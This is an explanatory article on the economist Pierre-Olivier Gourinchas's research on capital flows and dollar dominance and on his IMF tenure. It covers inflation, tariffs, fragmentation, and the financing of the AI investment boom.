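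If productivity matters so much, capital should at least go where productivity is rising. A country that is catching up has reason to borrow abroad, both to invest in new opportunities and to consume some of its future income early. In *Capital Flows to Developing Countries* (2009), Gourinchas and Jeanne tested this for 68 developing countries between 1980 and 2000. They measured net capital inflows by the average current account deficit as a share of GDP and compared them with the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra workers and machines do not explain.

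The relationship had the wrong sign, with each additional percentage point of annual productivity growth associated with capital inflows that were lower by 0.78 per cent of GDP. Productivity in Korea grew by 4.1 per cent a year and the country invested 34 per cent of its GDP, yet it received almost no net foreign capital. In Madagascar productivity fell by 1.5 per cent a year and investment barely reached 3 per cent of GDP, but inflows averaged 7 per cent. Gourinchas and Jeanne called this the "allocation puzzle". Eswar Prasad, Raghuram Rajan and Arvind Subramanian had found a similar pattern, and it persisted when they left out the countries that received the most foreign aid. Aid could otherwise have explained the pattern, since it goes to countries that are doing badly.

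To find where the theory fails, Gourinchas and Jeanne added two "wedges" to the standard growth model, which work like hidden taxes. The investment wedge τ makes investors keep only part of what capital earns:

(1 − τ) × domestic return = world return

where both returns include the original capital. If the world pays 5 per cent and τ is 0.05, domestic capital must earn 1.05 / 0.95 − 1 = 10.5 per cent before anyone will invest. Corruption or the risk of expropriation could have this effect. The saving wedge does the same to households' reward for saving. For each country, they worked out the two wedges needed to reproduce its actual investment and saving.

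Countries with faster productivity growth invested more, but their saving rose even more and the surplus went abroad, so obstacles to investment could not explain the puzzle. The model can match this pattern only if fast-growing countries behave as though they subsidised saving and stagnating countries behave as though they taxed it.

In the version published four years later, Gourinchas and Jeanne (2013) also linked the pattern to governments' purchases of foreign reserves. Laura Alfaro, Şebnem Kalemli-Özcan and Vadym Volosovych went further in 2014, finding that official flows account for all of the perverse pattern and that private capital goes to the faster-growing countries, as the textbook predicts. Their finding weakens the case that markets misallocate capital, but it leaves open why governments save so much abroad, and whether they do it for their exporters or on behalf of citizens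 who have few good assets at home.

Later theories mostly explain the puzzle by the behaviour of citizens. Benhima (2013), in *A Reappraisal of the Allocation Puzzle through the Portfolio Approach*, showed that the puzzle disappears if entrepreneurs cannot insure against the failure of their own projects. As they invest more, they also want a larger safe reserve, which they hold abroad. A Bank of Canada study, *Capital Flows to Developing Countries: Is There an Allocation Puzzle?*, assumes instead that consumers have little access to credit. Fast-growing countries accumulate safe assets, the world interest rate falls, and slow-growing countries respond by reducing their own holdings. This nearly connects Gourinchas's two lines of research, because demand for safe assets explains capital flows among poor countries as well as from poor to rich.

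### Trade priced in dollars

Gourinchas studied the dollar's role in trade with Gita Gopinath and four others in *Dominant Currency Paradigm* (2020). Firms in much of the world set export prices in dollars, even when neither side of the sale is American, and change them slowly. A devaluation therefore does less to raise exports than in the textbook model, where exporters set prices in their own currency and a devaluation makes their goods cheaper abroad. Suppose a Colombian firm sells shirts to Brazil for $10 each and the peso loses a tenth of its value against the dollar. The Brazilian buyer still pays $10 and orders no more shirts, though the Colombian firm earns more pesos on each. Everything Colombia imports at dollar prices costs about 11 per cent more in pesos. The trade balance improves mainly because Colombians buy less, which makes devaluation a more painful remedy than the textbook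 model suggests. *Dominant Currency Paradigm* also found that when the dollar rises by 1 per cent against all other currencies, trade among countries other than the United States falls by about 0.6 per cent within a year.

### The dollar in 2026

Gourinchas does not think this dominance is ending. Shalal (2026) interviewed him on 26 June, four days before he left the Fund, for *IMF chief economist Gourinchas says global economy remains firmly ‘dollar-centered’*. "We are very firmly in the dollar-centered world," he said, adding that this could change at some point but that the past ten years had brought only very minor shifts. He attributed much of gold's steep price rise to exchange-traded funds, which let investors buy into gold without storing it, and to the companies behind stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency. Shalal paraphrases him as saying that even central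 banks were not actively buying. That is hard to reconcile with the record for the decade he was describing, since central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, about twice their earlier pace.

Eichengreen is more worried than Gourinchas. The dollar's share of the world's reserves has fallen from just over 70 per cent at the turn of the century to just under 60 per cent, and foreigners hold a smaller share of Treasury debt than they did before the financial crisis. Money is still pouring into American AI companies, but he sees this as evidence about the US economy and not obviously about the monetary system. His figures show a slow decline from a very high level, which fits Gourinchas's description of the present but fits less well with Gourinchas's calm about the trend.

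Liao, Prasad and Zhang (2026), in *Financial Innovation and the International Monetary System*, agree with Gourinchas. They find that the dollar dominates most of global finance, with the euro and the renminbi competing for second place, and expect dollar stablecoins, if anything, to strengthen its lead. Liao works for Circle, which issues a dollar stablecoin.

Gourinchas gave his own account in a lecture at the Austrian central bank in Vienna on 28 September 2026. In the abstract of *The International Monetary System* (2026), he describes a world in which trade already has many centres but finance has only one, built on the dollar and on Treasury debt as the global safe asset. He finds that the classical theories of the stability of such a system cannot explain this combination. The best known, Robert Triffin's theory from 1960, held that the world's need for dollars would outgrow the gold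 backing them.

He sees the main dangers as geoeconomic fragmentation (the splitting of trade and finance along political lines) and domestic imbalances in the United States and China. The organisers' report, wiiw's *Global Economy Lecture 2026* (2026), lists rising US debt, fragmentation and financial innovation as the risks.

The emphasis on domestic imbalances is a change from 2008, when Gourinchas and his co-authors played down US budget deficits, but it is consistent with the test they used then, the direction of real interest rates. Rates were falling in the 2000s, which pointed to a shortage of assets. They have risen since 2021, as the model predicts when a government overspends. Liang and Gallagher object that the IMF's similar focus on national saving and investment misses the root cause, which they locate in the international financial system itself. Part of their objection seems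 close to the 2008 view of Gourinchas and his co-authors, who called capital flows "primarily an asset market phenomenon".

He raised "synthetic reserve assets" as a possible remedy. The term usually means securities that pool several governments' bonds and give one class of investors the first claim on the payments. If that class is entitled to 70 of every 100 dollars in the pool, it loses nothing unless the pool loses more than 30 per cent. In the terms of the 2008 model, this would increase the world's supply of safe assets without requiring the United States to borrow more. It would work less well if the pooled bonds all lost value together in a crisis, and the new securities would have to compete with a Treasury market that is far larger and easier to trade in.

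## What he argued as IMF chief economist

Gourinchas spent much of his time at the IMF explaining shocks that few forecasters had expected: the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American tariffs of April 2025 and a war in the Middle East from February 2026. He wrote articles and gave interviews under his own name. He also directed the *World Economic Outlook*, which the Fund's staff produce together. According to a notice in the 2026 edition, the report's views are those of the staff and not necessarily those of the Executive Directors, who represent member governments. Georgieva, as managing director, spoke for the institution.

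### Inflation

Prices were already rising fast when Gourinchas arrived, because spending had recovered from the pandemic more quickly than supply. In April 2022 he argued that the war in Ukraine would add to this pressure, and by July he was calling inflation a major concern, according to the IMF's summaries of his articles.

He later studied the causes with three IMF colleagues, Mai Chi Dao, Daniel Leigh and Prachi Mishra, in *Understanding the International Rise and Fall of Inflation since 2020* (2024). They divided inflation in 21 economies into two parts:

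headline inflation = core inflation + headline shock

Headline inflation is the rise in the whole cost of living. For core inflation they used a weighted median, the price change in the middle when all goods are ranked by how much their prices rose. It barely moves when a few prices, such as petrol, jump. The headline shock is the difference between headline and core inflation. They explained core inflation by expected inflation, the strength of the economy, and the delayed effect of earlier headline shocks, since higher energy prices make other things more expensive to produce.

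Suppose people expect 2 per cent inflation, an energy shock adds 3 points, and a third of it feeds into other prices a year later. Headline inflation is 5 per cent in the first year, 3 per cent in the second and then 2 per cent again. In most of the 21 economies, shocks of this kind and their delayed effects explained most of both the rise and the fall in inflation. Energy prices were the largest source. Overheating was a secondary cause, though it mattered more in the United States than elsewhere.

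This finding is slightly at odds with his advice. In January 2023 he wrote that the fight against inflation was starting to work but that central banks had to continue it. That June, three months after Silicon Valley Bank failed, he, Tobias Adrian and Gita Gopinath argued that central banks could contain financial turmoil and still fight inflation. If energy shocks would have faded anyway, high interest rates were less necessary. He answered that central banks also have to stop people from expecting high inflation to last. The 2024 study takes expectations as given, so it cannot show how far they would have risen if central banks had stopped early.

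The world economy grew faster under high interest rates than the Fund had forecast, but inflation fell more slowly. In October 2022 Gourinchas expected about a third of the world economy to contract that year or the next. The *Outlook* update of January 2023 forecast growth of 3.1 per cent and inflation of 4.3 per cent for 2024. The actual figures were 3.3 and 5.8 per cent, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). In May 2024 he said in the IMF podcast *Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas on the Global Outlook* (2024) that the feared global recession had not come. The slow fall in inflation supports his warning against easing too soon, and the growth figures suggest that following his advice reduced growth less than he had feared.

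In October 2024 Gourinchas called for a "triple pivot" towards lower interest rates, sounder public finances and reforms to raise growth. World inflation fell to 4.1 per cent in 2025. Before the war in the Middle East, the Fund's staff expected it to fall to 3.8 per cent in 2026, but in April 2026 they raised that forecast to 4.4 per cent. The staff had once forecast that US inflation would return to the 2 per cent target in 2025, but it did not. Gourinchas blamed tariffs, lower immigration and extra demand from the AI boom.

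### Tariffs and fragmentation

Geoeconomic fragmentation, the splitting of the world economy along political lines, includes tariffs on a rival's goods, bans on selling it advanced chips, and subsidies for companies that move production to friendly countries. The IMF put the long-run cost of greater trade restrictions at up to 7 per cent of world output, or about $7.4 trillion, in *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation*. That is the top of a wide range. Shekhar Aiyar and other IMF economists had estimated in January 2023 that the cost could be as low as 0.2 per cent if the split was mild and countries adapted easily.

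Gourinchas also doubted that tariffs would reduce deficits as their supporters wanted. A country's current account equals its saving minus its investment, so a tariff reduces a deficit only if it makes the country save more or invest less. Otherwise, when imports fall, the currency tends to strengthen and exports tend to fall too. In April 2026 he and Christian Mumssen called tariffs and industrial policy a costly and unreliable remedy for imbalances.

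The tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025 were the hardest test of the Fund's forecasting under Gourinchas. The table shows how the staff's figures for 2025 growth (in per cent) changed.

| Date | World | United States |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| April 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| July 2025 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| October 2025 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| January 2026 (estimate) | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| April 2026 (estimate) | 3.4 | 2.1 |

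The April 2025 forecast for world growth was therefore 0.6 percentage points too low. The trade forecast was off by much more. The staff expected world trade to grow by 1.7 per cent in 2025, but it grew by 5.1 per cent, according to the IMF's *Global Economy Tested Again* (2026).

Falling tariffs are part of the explanation. The average US rate fell from about 25 per cent in April 2025 to 18.5 per cent by January 2026, To Vima reported. In *Global Economic Outlook Shows Modest Change Amid Policy Shifts and Complex Forces* (October 2025), Gourinchas added that most countries had not retaliated, and that companies had imported early and found new supply routes. He also credited a weaker dollar, easy credit, government spending in China and Germany, and the AI boom.

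The AI boom's direct effect on world growth was small. Technology spending added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. The United States makes up about 15 per cent of the world economy in the Fund's growth figures, so this spending directly added less than 0.05 points to world growth (0.3 × 0.15). The boom also brought orders to Asian chipmakers, which added to its effect on the world economy, but that contribution is harder to measure.

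Gourinchas wrote that it would be "premature and incorrect" to conclude that the tariffs had done no harm. US growth was lower and inflation higher than the Fund had forecast before the tariffs, which supports his view, but lower immigration has the same two effects, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the tariffs. World growth ended slightly above the January 2025 forecast, so his case for the world as a whole rests on a judgement that growth would have been higher without the tariffs.

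"The tariff shock is here," Gourinchas said in October 2025 (Rugaber 2025, *‘It was the internet then, it is AI now’*). He warned that further tariffs and broken supply chains could lower world output by 0.3 per cent in 2026. Clearer trade agreements could raise it by 0.4 per cent, and a return to the tariffs of 2024 by another 0.3 per cent.

His claim that American companies were bearing the cost of the tariffs was better supported. If the United States puts a 20 per cent tariff on a $100 product, the foreign exporter bears the full cost only if it cuts its price to about $83, so that the American importer still pays $100 in total. But import prices excluding the tariff had hardly changed. Studies that the Fund's staff cited in April 2026 also found that the cost had fallen mostly on US importers and consumers.

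Twice under Gourinchas, in April 2025 and April 2026, the *Outlook* replaced its usual central forecast with a range of scenarios. He told Shalal that both shocks had too little precedent, but that the Fund should not use scenarios this way too often. Scenarios show uncertainty, but they also make a forecast harder to fault. In 2026 the three scenarios for the war put world growth at 3.1, 2.5 or about 2 per cent. The Fund's next update, published a week after he left, put it at 3.0 per cent.

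In his last weeks at the Fund he turned to "choke points", such as a scarce mineral or a shipping lane that one country controls. In June 2026, Covalenco's *IMF: Economic Wars Are Doomed to Fail* summarised a *Financial Times* interview in which he argued that exploiting them is self-defeating. If a country restricts rare earth metals, its customers develop other sources. If it closes the Strait of Hormuz, they build pipelines around it. Similarly, he thought other countries would have more reason to abandon the dollar if the United States used it as a weapon. He told Shalal that such tools give leverage at first but "almost never work" in the medium to long term.

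Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger reached a similar conclusion in a framework that the Fund's magazine, Finance & Development (2026), described that month. They argued that choke points confer great power, but that using them too much drives other countries to find alternatives. Gourinchas's best evidence was that the European Union had signed trade agreements with India and with a group of South American countries within a year, after decades of talks. Governments can still care more about the short run, and may accept losing leverage in ten years if they win a concession this year. When China and the United States restricted each other's access to rare earths and semiconductors in 2025, a truce soon followed that lowered tariffs and paused the export controls.

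After leaving the IMF, Gourinchas wrote in the *New York Times* in July 2026 that the invasion of Ukraine, the tariffs and the war in the Middle East were "interconnected symptoms of a deeper fragmentation". The World Socialist Web Site's *A revealing comment from former IMF chief economist* (2026) treated the essay as franker than anything he could have written in office, but he had already said much the same to the *Financial Times* while at the Fund. The three shocks had different immediate causes, and "fragmentation" may describe what they have in common without explaining why they happened.

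### The AI boom

Gourinchas set out his view of AI investment most fully in an October 2025 Reuters interview, which Carrier Management republished. He compared the investment to the internet boom of the late 1990s. In both periods, he said, a new technology pushed up share prices, shareholders felt richer and spent more, and the extra demand added to inflation before the technology had made the economy more productive. If profits then disappointed investors, share prices could crash.

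He also argued that the AI boom was smaller than the dot-com boom. AI-related investment had risen by less than 0.4 per cent of US GDP since 2022, compared with a rise of 1.2 per cent of GDP in dot-com investment between 1995 and 2000. The periods differ in length, but the AI increase per year was still only a little over half as large.

Third, he argued that AI investment was "not financed by debt", because technology companies were paying with their own cash. Suppose a data centre that cost 100 turns out to be worth 60. If shareholders paid for all of it, they lose 40 and the damage largely stops with them. If they put in 20 and borrowed 80, they lose their 20 and the lenders lose another 20. Lenders with small reserves may then sell other assets or stop lending, which is how losses on American mortgages became a global crisis in 2008. Gourinchas therefore thought an AI crash could hurt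 shareholders and slow the economy without endangering the banks. He acknowledged that frightened investors could also sell other assets, putting lenders outside the banking system under strain.

Reuters also reported that he said companies had paid for the 1990s boom mainly with cash. That understates the role of debt, since telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and WorldCom's failure in 2002 was the largest American bankruptcy up to then. The banking system still survived, which supports his conclusion even though the borrowing weakens his premise.

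The premise about AI was soon out of date. Oracle had already sold $18 billion of bonds the month before the interview. In January 2026, Adrian and Gourinchas (2026) wrote in *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* that debt financing was becoming more common and could amplify a shock. In October 2026, Georgieva (2026) wrote in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the companies that build the largest data centres had gone from issuing less than 1 per cent of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, to issuing 10 per cent over two years.

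Given that figure, the boom in 2026 cannot be described as "not financed by debt". But the figure measures the companies' share of new bonds, not their debts relative to their profits, so it does not settle whether a crash would cause a financial crisis. Very profitable companies can repay a lot of borrowing even if their AI projects fail. Georgieva was nonetheless more worried than Gourinchas had been a year earlier. She pointed to circular deals, in which a data-centre company invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the same company's computing capacity. If the developer fails, the company loses both its investment and a customer. She wrote that in a severe case, losses could spread around the world.

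In the January article, Adrian and Gourinchas also estimated that US shares were overvalued by only about half as much as during the internet boom, because profits were stronger. But the stock market had grown from 132 per cent of US output in 2001 to 226 per cent. On those figures, correcting an overvaluation half as large would destroy about 86 per cent as much wealth relative to output as in 2001 (0.5 × 226 / 132). Foreigners would bear more of the loss than in 2001, since they own a larger share of American companies.

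The *Outlook* update of the same month quantified both outcomes. A moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would cut world growth in 2026 by 0.4 percentage points, from 3.3 to 2.9 per cent. Rapid adoption of AI could instead add up to 0.3 points in 2026 and between 0.1 and 0.8 points a year in the medium term. Georgieva's estimate of about half a point a year over the next decade lies within that range.

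The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* described a further risk. Even if AI makes the economy more productive, competition between AI companies could force down their prices, so that customers receive most of the benefit and investors are disappointed. The edition's two main downside scenarios dealt with the war, and both were worse than the AI correction, lowering growth in 2026 by 0.8 and 1.3 percentage points.

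The gains from AI also depend on how ready each country is to use it. The Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which the Research Department developed under Gourinchas, scores 174 economies from 0 to 1 on digital infrastructure, workers' skills and labour policies, innovation and links to other economies, and regulation. The first results averaged 0.68 for advanced economies, 0.46 for emerging ones and 0.32 for low-income countries, with Singapore first at 0.80. Georgieva wrote that advanced economies are three times better equipped than low-income ones in digital infrastructure. The index measures the conditions for using AI rather than actual use, and rich countries would score well on most of its components even if AI did not exist.

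Since leaving the Fund, Gourinchas has focused publicly on fragmentation and the monetary system. Neither his July 2026 essay nor his Vienna lecture that September was mainly about AI.

### Research and lending

In the farewell statement that Ada Derana reprinted, the Fund credited Gourinchas with advancing its work on inflation, fragmentation and global imbalances, and said members had particularly valued his scenarios for the war. It also said he had contributed extensively to "program work", meaning its loans and their conditions.

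That last claim is relevant to Federico Sibaja's complaint, quoted by the Bretton Woods Project, that IMF lending ignored the Fund's own findings on austerity. The April 2023 *Outlook*, which Gourinchas directed, gives some support to the complaint. It found that the average attempt to cut a budget deficit had almost no effect on public debt as a share of GDP, partly because the cuts slowed growth. It also found that well-timed and well-designed cuts were more likely to succeed. In 2025 Gourinchas advised governments to repair their finances gradually but without further delay, which is compatible with that finding.

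A chief economist has limited control over IMF loans. A country that needs a loan negotiates with a team from the IMF department for its region. Other departments, including Research, comment on the proposed terms. The managing director then recommends the programme to the Executive Board, which decides, with votes weighted largely by the size of members' economies. Gourinchas could object to a condition but could not remove it. The Fund does not publish the departments' comments when it approves a loan, so outsiders cannot tell how often he objected.

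He had more say over the Fund's general advice. In March 2022, two months after he arrived, he and four senior colleagues explained that the Fund had changed its position on capital flows and now thought countries should, in some circumstances, be able to limit foreign borrowing before it causes a crisis. Most of the research that prompted the change was done before he joined.
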